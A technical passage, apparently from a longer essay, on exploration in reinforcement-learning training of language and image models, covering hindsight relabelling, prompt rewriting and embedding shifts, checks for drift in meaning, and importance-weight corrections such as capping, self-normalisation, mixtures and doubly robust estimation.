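In Ms. Pac-Man, Rauber and colleagues used at most three of up to 28 goals per attempt to save computation. When they used all the achieved goals and only two attempts per update, hindsight was ahead there too, by 6.58 to 5.29, though with wide error margins. Leaving out the weights made the method more sensitive to its settings. Neither this method nor HER was better on every task. HER did better in the four rooms and in Ms. Pac-Man but learned nothing on the pushing task.

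For a language model, relabelling could make the weights much less extreme. In the invoice example, the dollar total had a weight of 0.1 when the trainer credited the user's prompt. If a plain request for dollars produces that answer 80% of the time, crediting that request gives a weight of 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. But the proof assumes that the trainer considers every goal, whether or not the attempt reached it. If a second model instead reads the response and picks one request that it answers well, the guarantee no longer holds.

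### Requests the model can already fulfil

Even an unbiased method can train the model on the wrong requests. A relabelled request is one the model has just fulfilled, and it may be easier or vaguer than anything a user would ask. For example, a failed proof about prime numbers fulfils "write a paragraph about prime numbers". If all eight samples in a group fulfil that request, grading them on it produces another zero-advantage group. But a label that describes every detail of the response teaches the model little beyond copying.

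*Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a minimum success rate for such training in a simplified setting, where every goal is equally common and training fits the relabelled data perfectly. The average success rate is then at least the share of goals that appear as labels. If the labels cover 60 of 100 goals, the model succeeds at least 60% of the time, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 40 goals. For the goals that are covered, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas with the basic policy gradient it grows with the square of the size.

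For robots, easy labels often lead to harder ones. An untrained arm barely moves the box, so the first labels are for small movements. As the arm improves, it pushes the box farther, and those positions become labels too. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. It works because pushing the box 40 cm takes much the same movement as pushing it 30 cm. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may have much less in common with the right one.

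The choice of label also affected their results. They tried labeling each step with the final position of the attempt, random positions from the same attempt, positions from later in the attempt than that step, and positions from anywhere in training. Later positions worked best, with four or eight labels per step, and were the only choice that led to almost perfect performance on the sliding task. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the data still carried the original targets. HER also helped when the user cared about a single target, but learning was faster when the attempts had varied targets.

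### Grading every attempt on every goal

The trainer can avoid choosing a label by using all of them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Craftax, a video game that generates a new world for each attempt. The 512 goals range from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. The network, LEO, outputs values for all 512 goals at once instead of taking one goal as input, so each step of an attempt updates the values for every goal in a single pass. This is only 34% slower than training on one goal. Making 512 relabelled copies would be 264 times slower than LEO.

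It should also remove the survivorship bias, because the trainer no longer chooses goals by looking at the outcome. All 100 attempts at the shortcut would count towards G, including the 90 failures.

LEO clearly outperformed HER on the 512 goals, but HER did better on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. LEO was also often worse at easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network having to account for every goal when the player wants only one. They therefore added a second network that does receive the goal and learns from LEO, and this combination did best in both versions of the game.

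The goal of collecting a piece of coal shows how this approach can help with requests that the model rarely fulfils. An ordinary network trained alone never learned to collect coal. LEO learned a rough method early, which produced some successes when the trainer asked for coal, and the second network learned from these to collect it reliably. Coal was on the list of goals from the start, so the trainer could recognise a lucky success during an attempt at something else.

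LEO needs a finite list of goals and an automatic check for each. A language-model trainer could write such a list for properties like an answer's language, length or currency. Most requests are too open-ended for this. For a mathematics problem that the model never solves, the list would include the right answer, but no attempt would reach it.

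## When a changed prompt is still the same request

A changed prompt x′ makes the same request as the user's prompt x if every possible response y earns the same reward under both, or R(y|x) = R(y|x′). The trainer can then grade a response against either prompt and get the same result. Which prompt is credited still affects how fast the model improves under x and which habits it picks up, but the model won't be rewarded for answering the wrong request. If some responses are good under one prompt and bad under the other, what the model learns depends mainly on which prompt the trainer grades against.

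### A red cube on a blue sphere

Suppose a user asks an image model for "a red cube on a blue sphere" (x). The model keeps leaving out one of the objects, so the trainer shortens the prompt to "a cube and a sphere" (x′) and samples eight images from the model.

| Picture | Number | Advantage, graded on x | Advantage, graded on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube on a blue sphere | 1 | +0.875 | +0.25 |
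| Cube and sphere in other colours or positions | 5 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| One object missing | 2 | −0.125 | −0.75 |

Grading on x′ rewards six pictures, five of which the user would reject. If the trainer credits these grades to x, the model learns that "red", "blue" and "on" make no difference. The same grades are harmless if the trainer credits them to x′, because all six pictures show a cube and a sphere. The model practices drawing both objects, and some of that may carry over to x.

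Grading on x rewards only the picture the user wanted. But if the trainer then credits x′, the model learns to draw a red cube on a blue sphere for anyone who asks for a cube and a sphere. This is harmless if nobody would ever send x′, but people do send short prompts to image models.

In this example x′ is looser than x, but x′ can also be stricter, as in "a red cube on a blue sphere, in watercolour". Grading on x′ then never rewards a picture that breaks the user's request, but it penalises correct pictures in every other style. If the trainer credits x, the result is the same as for the poem in French.

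When the trainer credits x, grading on x is the safe choice, however far the meaning of x′ has drifted. The main effect of drift is then that fewer samples will satisfy the user.

### Rewritten prompts in PromptRL

Image models need help with exploration partly because they have become so good at following prompts. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's pictures for the same prompt were, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Pictures from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.58 to 0.72, and those from the newer FLUX.1-dev scored 0.92 to 0.93. When a language model reworded the prompt for each picture, FLUX's score fell to 0.84 to 0.85.

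Reinforcement learning can also tie a model to the wording of its training prompts, so that it does worse on a paraphrase that a person would read as the same request. The GenEval benchmark checks whether a picture has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. A model trained with FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, scored 0.92 on GenEval's own prompts and 0.81 on a language model's paraphrases of them. Stable Diffusion 3, an image model without such training, scored higher on the paraphrases (0.63) than on the original prompts (0.58), so the paraphrases can't have lost much of the meaning.

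PromptRL trains the rewriter and the image model together:

1. For each user prompt, the image model draws two pictures from the original wording and six from rewritten versions.
2. The trainer computes advantages across all eight pictures.
3. The image model learns from all eight, and the update credits each picture to the prompt that produced it.
4. The rewriter learns from the advantages of the six rewritten prompts.

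The paper's formula also scores each picture against the prompt that produced it. Taken literally, it rewards the rewriter for making requests easier. In the cube example, dropping the colours and the position would raise the success rate to six in eight. The reward has one term for the picture and one for the format of the rewriter's output, but none for keeping the request's meaning.

This probably didn't happen with the GenEval reward. GenEval's checker uses the original prompt's list of required objects, colours and positions, so the formula may be loose notation. The test results are also evidence against it, because the benchmark grades pictures on the original requirements, and a rewriter that had learned to drop colours or positions would have lowered those scores. Instead, using the trained rewriter at test time raised the score for matching colours to objects from 0.85 to 0.90 and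 the score for positions from 0.93 to 0.99. Which version of the prompt the trainer passes to the reward model matters much more when that model takes the prompt as text.

An ablation varied the number of original prompts in each group of eight. The scores are for users' own prompts, without the rewriter.

| Original prompts per group | GenEval, overall | GenEval, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.22 |
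| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Training only on rewritten prompts still raised the overall score by 17 points, compared with 28 when two images in each group came from the original prompt. Much of the skill therefore carried over from one wording to another, though much less did for positions.

The drop with only one picture from the original prompt is odd. Wang and colleagues explain that the rewriter soon finds prompts that suit the image model better, so that picture keeps getting a negative advantage. But when the trainer credits each picture to its own prompt, the baseline mainly adds noise. Rewritten prompts also set most of the baseline when two pictures come from the original prompt, so this explanation can hardly account for a difference of 17 points. The paper gives only one score per setting, so chance may explain part of the drop.

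PromptRL's headline GenEval score of 0.97 was measured with the rewriter in use. On users' own prompts it scored 0.94, while training the image model alone with twice as many samples gave 0.93. The image model's own gain was clearer for rendering text in pictures, where it scored 0.97 compared with 0.93. The model also remained sensitive to wording. When a different language model rewrote the prompts at test time, the GenEval score fell to 0.88, worse than with no rewriting.

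Wang and colleagues also tested image editing, where rewriting seems riskier. When an untrained rewriter rephrased the instructions for an editing model, the average reward fell from 1.19 to 1.01. For instructions to change an attribute of an object, it fell from 1.15 to 0.48. Such instructions often depend on a single word, so a careless rewrite could easily change the requested edit, although the model might also have handled unfamiliar wording poorly. After joint training, the average reward was 1.43 with the rewriter and 1.36 without it.

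### Changing the embedding and crediting the original

*Embedding-perturbed Exploration Preference Optimization for Flow Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same loss of variety. As training succeeds, the pictures in a group become so alike that comparing them gives almost no useful update. The paper's method, E²PO, explores by shifting the prompt's embedding.

Paper Notes' summary of *E²PO* describes two training stages. In the first, the trainer freezes the image model and learns a set of shifts to each prompt's embedding. One part of the objective pushes the shifted embeddings apart. The other holds each one at a fixed cosine similarity to the original, so that it can neither collapse back to the original nor drift too far from it. In the second stage, the shifts stay fixed and the image model trains on groups that mix the original embedding with shifted ones.

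An image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, settling the composition early and the details late. E²PO therefore fades out each shift as the noise decreases. If the shift covers the noisier half of the process, it starts at full strength, falls to half strength when a quarter of the noise is gone, and reaches zero when half is gone. Keeping it at full strength throughout caused artefacts and drift in meaning.

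E²PO credits every picture to the user's original prompt embedding, even if a shifted embedding produced it, and applies no importance weight. The trainer also has little choice but to grade pictures against the user's prompt, because a shifted embedding has no text of its own for a checker to read.

E²PO reached 0.932 on GenEval with 48 pictures per prompt, using four noise samples for each of 12 versions of the embedding. DiffusionNFT, the method it builds on, reached 0.917 with 48 pictures and 0.922 with 24. The often-quoted rise from 0.917 to 0.932 therefore compares two trained models, while the untrained model scored 0.263. The gain in accuracy is small, and the better argument for E²PO is that it preserves more variety. On one diversity measure, the untrained model scored 0.392, E²PO 0.322 and DiffusionNFT with 48 pictures 0.196.

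E²PO trained more slowly and reached a lower best result when the original embedding was left out of the group, and PromptRL also did worse without original prompts. But PromptRL credits the rewritten prompt while E²PO credits the original, and nobody has compared these choices on the same image model.

Keeping cosine similarity fixed guards only roughly against drift. "A red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" describe different scenes, but they contain the same words and are likely to have similar embeddings. A faithful paraphrase in unusual words may be further from the original prompt.

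### How far a prompt can usefully move

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, measured usefulness at five distances from the question. They added text to mathematics and programming prompts, drew 40 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was right. The added text was one of the following:

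- ideas unrelated to the task, such as flavours for baking
- loosely related ideas about learning or knowledge
- ideas for solving the problem itself
- a rephrasing of the question
- a word-for-word repetition of the question

Success rose and then fell along this scale. Ideas for solving the problem helped most, while unrelated ideas and plain repetition didn't help and sometimes did harm. In a separate test with 100 solutions per programming problem, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% of the problems with the plain prompt, 81.6% with nonsense verse added, and 89.9% with varied advice on strategy. Huang and colleagues did get gains from pseudo-Latin filler, but they used much smaller models and added the filler only after eight failures.

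The paper explains the pattern with two quantities. *Dispersion* is how much the chance of solving a given problem varies between changed prompts. *Fidelity* is high when no changed prompt is much worse than the plain one across all problems. Suppose one prompt solves problem 1 half the time and never solves problem 2, and another prompt does the reverse. Eight samples from either prompt alone solve about half of the problems, while four samples from each prompt give a 94% chance of solving any given problem. Repeating the question adds almost no dispersion, and adding text about baking may reduce fidelity.

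These experiments involve no training, so a trainer can learn from them which changes produce successes but not which prompt to credit. The benefit also became unreliable when Wang and colleagues took the most common answer to each problem instead of looking for any correct one. Rewarding agreement with the majority is therefore especially risky for a trainer who has no checker, because if most samples come from prompts whose meaning has changed, the most common answer may be to the wrong request.

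Keeping the meaning is not enough to make a prompt useful. Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions from their search with five random paraphrases per task, written by a vision-language model that had not seen what the robot did, and kept the rest of the training the same. The paraphrases worked about as well as ordinary noise in the robot's movements, and the searched instructions did better. Some of the instructions that worked described the task poorly, such as "do not close the cabinet close microwave". Grading the robot on the instruction instead of the task would have required instructions much more faithful to the task.

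### Teaching the model which words matter

*Counterfactual augmentation* deliberately uses prompts with a different meaning. The trainer changes one feature of an example, works out the new label, and adds the new example to the data. In 2019 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones. Training on both versions helped, because the two reviews in a pair differed in little except the words that expressed the opinion.

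The picture of a red cube on a blue sphere can provide similar data:

| Prompt attached to the picture | Correct reward | What the model learns if the trainer copies the old reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cube on a blue sphere" | 1 | The correct lesson |
| "a blue cube on a red sphere" | 0 | It doesn't matter which object has which colour |
| "a crimson cube resting on a blue ball" | 1 | The correct lesson |

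With the right labels, the model learns from these examples that swapping the colours matters and that saying "crimson" for "red" barely does. If the second row's label is copied instead, the model learns that swapping the colours doesn't matter. Crediting one advantage to two prompts amounts to copying the label, so it is only as sound as the assumption that the rewording didn't change the reward. That assumption holds by design for Jiang and colleagues' robot.

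Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses, have a related weakness. *RRM* (2024) finds that they can't properly separate how well a response fits its prompt from qualities unrelated to the prompt, such as length and formatting. The remedy is to add comparisons between responses to the prompt and responses to other prompts. A plain answer to the prompt should beat a long, neatly formatted answer to a different one, so the model can't rely on formatting alone.

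These automatic labels can also be wrong. If one user asks for a short poem and another for a poem about spring, a short poem about spring answers both. Marking it off-topic for the first user trains the reward model on a false label. *RRM* leaves filtering such pairs to future work.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) edits the response instead of the prompt, changing one quality that ought to matter, such as accuracy. An edit often changes other things too. Correcting an error may make an answer longer, and the reward model could then learn to prefer length. The method therefore adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

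For pictures, a trainer can swap keywords in the caption. The usual scorer, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a text, but it also tends to favour attractive pictures. The trainer scores the picture with the user's caption, scores it again with several altered captions, and uses the difference as the reward. In this made-up example there is one altered caption, with the colours swapped:

| Picture | Score with the user's caption | Score with the swapped caption | Difference |
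|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture, colours the wrong way round | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Plain picture, colours right | 0.28 | 0.25 | +0.03 |

The difference is higher for the right picture, even though the raw score is higher for the wrong one. This works only if the swap changes the prompt's meaning. "A cube next to a sphere" and "a sphere next to a cube" describe the same scene, so subtracting one score from the other removes the reward for a correct picture. The method also can't detect distinctions that the scorer misses. CLIP is poor at spatial relations, so for those the difference may be mostly noise.

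### Testing for drift in meaning

The most direct test is to grade the same responses on both requests. The trainer takes some responses from x and some from x′, sets aside those that fail on both, and counts how many of the rest pass on only one. Excluding shared failures matters for hard problems, because two checkers that reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. In the cube example, six pictures pass on at least one request, and five of those pass only on x′. If a hundred responses that pass on at least one request show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is probably below 3%.

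Responses from x′ alone aren't enough to show that x′ is still the same request as x. If x asks for a picture in any style and x′ asks for a watercolour, every successful response to x′ will satisfy both requests. Only the responses to x will include correct pictures in other styles, which fail on x′.

Some checkers can't grade x′, for instance because they only test whether a drawer is open. The trainer can then give x′ to a person or a language model that hasn't seen x, ask for every requirement a good response must meet, and compare that list with the user's request. This needs no samples, so it can remove bad rewrites before training begins.

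Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether a changed prompt lowers answer quality before using it. This test is good at finding useless prompts, but it can miss drift. In the invoice example, the added words raised success on the user's own request, even though half of the responses then stopped at the dollar figure.

The model's probabilities, which the trainer often has already, don't show whether two prompts make the same request. Jiang and colleagues report the average ratio of an action's probability under the user's prompt to its probability under the prompt in use, x′. It was 0.91 before training and 0.98 after 120 steps. For actions sampled under x′, this ratio is the importance weight, which averages about 1 whatever the two prompts mean, so it can't reveal drift. The KL divergence measures how differently the model behaves under the two prompts, but that doesn't establish whether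 the request has changed. "Close the microwave" and "push on the microwave door until it shuts" are requests for the same result but lead to completely different movements. A model that ignores colour words will draw the same pictures for two prompts that specify different colours.

After training, the trainer can check the model with two sets of prompt pairs. In the first set, the prompts in each pair differ in wording but not in meaning, so their scores should be about the same, unlike FlowGRPO's, which fell from 0.92 to 0.81. In the second, they differ in one word that matters, such as "a red cube" and "a green cube", and the colour in the picture should change with the word. If it changes less often than it did before training, some updates probably rewarded pictures that didn't show the requested colour.

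## When a biased update is worth its lower variance

Even if x′ makes the same request as x, a trainer who credits x still has to choose between a biased update and a noisy one. The usual way to compare them is by *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. For the average of n independent samples, it is

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n.

More samples shrink only the second term. If v_w is the variance with the importance weight, v_u the variance without it, and b the bias from leaving it out, the unweighted estimate has the smaller error when b² + v_u/n < v_w/n, which means

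n < (v_w − v_u)/b².

In the invoice example, the success rate is 0.05 under x and 0.30 under x′. Using unweighted rewards from x′ to estimate the success rate under x gives a bias of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.2 per sample. The weighted reward has no bias and a variance of 0.0058 per sample, so it has lower mean squared error at every sample size n. But real responses are long. Suppose each answer also contains 154 choices between two equally good tokens, whose probabilities are 0.50 and 0.50 under x and 0.61 and 0.39 under x′. The variance of the weighted reward then rises to about 17.3 per sample, and the unweighted estimate has lower mean squared error below roughly 274 samples.

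| Samples | Typical error with the weight | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| 274 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Groups of 8 or 16 are far below the threshold, but an error of 0.30 is still six times the success rate. Always guessing zero would give an error of only 0.05 and teach the model nothing, so a low error doesn't guarantee a useful update. Mean squared error also penalizes an update of the wrong length as much as one in the wrong direction, although a lower learning rate can fix the length.

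### Noise averages out if the model survives it

The formula above covers only one update, but a training run makes hundreds. If the steps are small and their errors independent, noise partly cancels across updates, while a constant bias keeps accumulating. After 100 updates, the accumulated bias is 100 times that of one update, but the accumulated noise is only about 10 times as large. With groups of eight, the weighted estimate would become more accurate than the unweighted one after 35 updates.

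Biases peculiar to single problems also tend to cancel across a batch, but the bias from a habit that the exploration prompts encourage on every problem, such as citing an instruction the user never gave, does not.

This argument assumes that the noise does no lasting damage. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which the sampling model lags several updates behind the model being trained. The prompt stays the same, but the old samples need the same kind of weight. With samples ten updates old and whole-response weights capped at 8, the effective sample size collapsed when training a 7-billion-parameter model. A few responses then dominated each update, the model moved abruptly away from the policy that had written the samples, and its accuracy fell sharply. A bad enough update changes what the model writes next, and later updates may not undo the damage.

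Their remedy is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the effective sample size and its value in ordinary training. If only a quarter of the samples effectively count, the step is half as long. They also choose the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update. In the invoice example, this baseline is 0.17 instead of 0.30, and it lowers the variance from 0.0090 to 0.0076. With both changes, training on old samples reached 71.6% on MATH-500, against 72.0% with fresh ones, and took 93 GPU hours instead of 134. The shorter steps slow learning, sometimes unnecessarily. In the invoice example, the rule would halve the step even though the heavily weighted answer hardly affects the gradient.

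### Capping the weights

*Truncation* replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap c. This introduces bias because it removes the excess w − c from any weight above the cap.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small mismatch that arises even with the same prompt and parameters. The software that samples responses and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change the route and occasionally produce a huge weight. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs.

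| Token weights | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme weights dropped | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on the token | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The theoretical bound on the squared error was more than twenty times larger with exact weights than with no weights, yet exact weights did better on two of the three models. Such bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to which version will train better.

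The best method sets the cap at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), where p is the token's probability according to the training software. The cap is therefore 2.84 when p is 0.2 and 1.23 when p is 0.9. The same disagreement between the two programs changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token, so a fixed cap distorts mostly unlikely tokens. On Qwen1.5-MoE, training with a fixed cap of 1.13 lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 8.9%.

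Raising the small weights was worse still. When Yu and colleagues required every weight to be at least (1 + p)/2, accuracy fell to 6.0%. This is a concern for leaving the weights out, which raises them all to 1, including the small weights of responses with new ideas. (LoPE's shaping function raises the small weights part of the way.) I would not apply the result directly to hints, though, because a tiny weight from a hint may mark a good idea, whereas one from a rounding difference marks a token that the training software treats as a mistake.

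A cap also doesn't help those ideas, because it only lowers large weights. Capping makes training steadier but leaves it as slow as before.

Some trainers reject samples with extreme weights instead. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that capping token weights and also rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch came close to a run with no mismatch. But *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that its corrections sometimes only postponed the collapse. With exploration prompts, rejection may also discard the responses the trainer changed the prompt to get. Ordinary clipping can discard parts of those responses too, and Nath and colleagues had to turn it off for hinted samples.

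### Dividing by the sum and softening the weights

Precup and colleagues' variant, which divides by the sum of the weights, is called *self-normalisation*. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is consistent, meaning the estimate approaches the truth as the number of samples grows. It also keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest rewards in the group.

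The bias is largest in small groups. With a single sample, the weight cancels and leaves the unweighted reward, so the estimate in the invoice example averages 0.30. With eight samples, it averages about 0.12, still more than twice the true value of 0.05.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) combines self-normalisation with a power α between 0 and 1. Each weight w becomes w^α, so α = 1 keeps the full weights and α = 0 makes them all equal. For each group, the trainer picks the largest α that gives a chosen effective sample size.

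In a group with three As, four Bs and one C, the full weights give an effective sample size of 1.4 out of 8. A trainer who wants at least 4 needs an α of about one half, which gives the square-root ratio that Jiang and colleagues use for their robot. C's weight then drops from 27 times A's to about 5 times. A group with more even weights would allow an α closer to 1.

In exchange, the trainer estimates the average reward for a blend of the two policies, not for the policy under x. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues bound the resulting bias for a fixed α, but not the additional bias from choosing α after seeing the samples. With samples 32 updates old, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with their method averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative and 34.2% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 18.5%, compared with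 16.2% for the best alternative.

### Sampling from both prompts

A trainer can also prevent extreme weights by drawing some samples from x itself. Suppose a quarter of the samples come from x and the rest from x′. The denominator of every weight is then the probability of the response under the mixture,

0.25 · π(y|x) + 0.75 · π(y|x′),

whichever prompt produced it. Since this is at least a quarter of π(y|x), no weight can exceed 4.

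| Answer | Probability under the mixture | Weight with x′ alone | Weight with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2375 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3875 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.3750 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The effective sample size rises from about 25% of the samples to 46%, and the estimate remains unbiased. The benefit is much larger for long responses because the average squared weight can't exceed 4 at any length. Otherwise, 200 tokens with odds of 61 to 39 would raise it to about 20,000.

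The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) calls these weights, known as the balance heuristic, nearly optimal in terms of variance. According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), they do less well when one of the sampling distributions is especially effective. This is the case when estimating the success rate in the invoice example, where the mixture raises the variance of the weighted reward from 0.0058 to 0.0080 and lowers the chance that a group of eight contains an A from 94% to 89%.

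Mixing doesn't speed up learning from new ideas either, because a response that is 1,000 times more likely under x′ gets a weight of about 1/750. The guarantee also requires the trainer to fix the shares in advance. It no longer holds for Guide and LoPE, which bring in the changed prompt only after every plain attempt has failed, so the plain samples in those groups are all failures.

Language-model trainers have begun to use such weights. *REX-RAG* (2025) applies them to a model that answers questions with retrieved documents and samples from both its normal policy and an exploration policy. *RL-PLUS* (2025) applies them to solutions from an outside source. Because the true probabilities of those solutions are unknown, it puts a mixture in the denominator, which introduces a bounded error.

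### Predicting the rewards of other answers

*Doubly robust* estimation adds a second model that predicts the reward R̂(y) of any response. The estimate from one sample y with reward r is

Σ π(k|x) · R̂(k) + w(y) · (r − R̂(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses k. The sum is the predicted success rate under x, and the remaining term corrects it using the sample. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that the bias is the average product of two errors, one in the predicted reward and one in the assumed sampling probability. If either is zero, so is the bias. A trainer who changes only the prompt knows the sampling probabilities, so poor predictions can add noise but not bias. If the trainer also caps the weights, only the part of the reward that the predictor missed contributes to the bias.

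Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. The variance falls by a factor of sixteen, from 0.0058 to 0.00036. But if the prediction for C is 0.1 instead, the variance rises to 0.034, almost six times its value without a predictor, because C's weight of 4.5 multiplies the error. A predictor for exploration samples therefore has to be most accurate on the failures that are common under the user's prompt, even though the exploration prompt may rarely produce them.

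No trainer can sum over every possible text. Jiang and Li instead apply the correction at each step, which for text would require a predicted chance of success after every possible next token. They note that even a perfect predictor cannot remove noise from random events or random rewards. Text generation with a reliable checker has neither, so a perfect predictor would remove all the sampling noise for a given prompt. The predictor would be the kind of second model that GRPO was designed to avoid. GRPO's baseline is the crudest version of the idea, since it predicts the same reward for every response.

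In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) get the predictions from people. Their main application is medicine, where an expert looks at a patient's record and estimates what would have happened under a different treatment.

Adding these imagined outcomes to the data as new cases can bias the average, even when they are correct. In their example, half of all patients do well (a reward of 1) and half do badly (0), whatever the treatment. The data contain one patient of each kind, and an expert correctly states that the patient who did well would also have done well with the other treatment. Counting this as a third case gives an average of 2/3 instead of 1/2, because the patient who did well is now counted twice.

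Tang and Wiens instead divide each case's weight among its real and imagined outcomes. If the shares are equal and every option has an outcome, the estimate is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by the new policy's probability of choosing that option, with no importance weight. If the imagined outcomes are right on average and no noisier than real ones, the variance is never higher than with ordinary weighting.

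Errors matter more when they concern common answers. If an annotator gives C a reward of 0.1, the estimated success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.122, because C makes up 90% of the answers under x and 80% of the samples from x′ contain no real C to correct the mistake.

In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the typical error fell from 0.113 with ordinary weighting to 0.013 with accurate annotations. The error was 0.070 when the annotations described what would happen under the old policy instead of the new one. A trainer who uses hints could easily make the same mistake by scoring a half-finished solution on how often the model completes it with the hint still in the prompt.

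### Fading out the exploration prompt

Phasing out x′ also stops the bias from growing. If the share of samples that use x′ falls linearly from 100% to zero by the middle of the run, the accumulated bias is a quarter of what it would be with x′ throughout, all else being equal. After that, problems the model still can't solve get no further help from x′.

Later training on x can repair only the damage that lowers the reward. It will make answers in dollars rarer, because they get no reward. But it does not favor A1 over A2, the correct answer that cites a missing instruction, because both get the same reward.

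### Adding noise to the model instead of the prompt

Exploration can leave the prompt unchanged. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (ICML), Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the parameters of the model that writes the samples, then update the clean model. The noise stays fixed for a whole response, so it can produce a consistently different approach. Responses are graded against the original request and have no added text to cite, but the noisy and clean models are still different policies. Bai, Wang and colleagues correct for this mismatch with capped token weights.

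The model solved 76.94% of problems within 256 attempts with the weights and 74.33% without them. Ordinary GRPO solved 74.7% in another comparison by Bai and colleagues, which suggests that most of the gain at that budget depended on the weights. However, they report that the unweighted version beat GRPO from 16 attempts upwards.

The gain can come with lower accuracy on single attempts. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the noise raised success within 256 attempts from 72.0% to 72.5% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 33.8% to 31.9%. Adjusting the noise to how confident and repetitive the model was gave better results on the main model, with 79.5% success within 256 attempts and 44.1% within two, compared with 74.7% and 42.7% for GRPO.

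*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) divides each group of 16 samples among four noisy copies of the model. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 42.99% to 44.04% on one model and from 45.37% to 46.88% on another, and fewer groups had zero advantage than with GRPO. This version needed whole-response weights and the rejection of extreme samples to stay stable. Training collapsed when the noise was about three times as strong, so the correction works only while the two policies stay fairly close.

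### Measurements that would settle a given case

Before training, a trainer can draw a few hundred responses under each prompt and compute the weights of those from x′. The weights should average close to 1. If the average is far below 1, the sample has missed the rare, heavy weights, and the computed effective sample size will be too high. Computing the variance of the weighted updates also helps, because the weights alone can overstate the noise. The success rate of the plain samples shows the bias in the estimated success rate. With these figures, the formula at the start of this section gives a rough threshold.

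The two parts of Xia and colleagues' hint reliance indicate what kind of bias to expect. The part due to a higher success rate mostly lengthens the unweighted update, which a smaller step can offset. The other part, the KL term, reflects a shift towards different kinds of success, such as A2 in the invoice example. If the KL term is close to zero, leaving out the weight is much safer, especially without a baseline.

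None of this shows how the model will generalise. To find out, the trainer has to start two runs from the same model, with the same sampling budget and separately tuned learning rates, and compare their success under x on problems kept out of training. The comparison should continue well past the first few dozen updates, because bias accumulates and an early lead may reverse. Detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 5,000 test responses per version. The runs should also be repeated, because results can vary considerably between them. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of three runs with the same fixed cap had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is larger than many of the gains that papers on exploration report.
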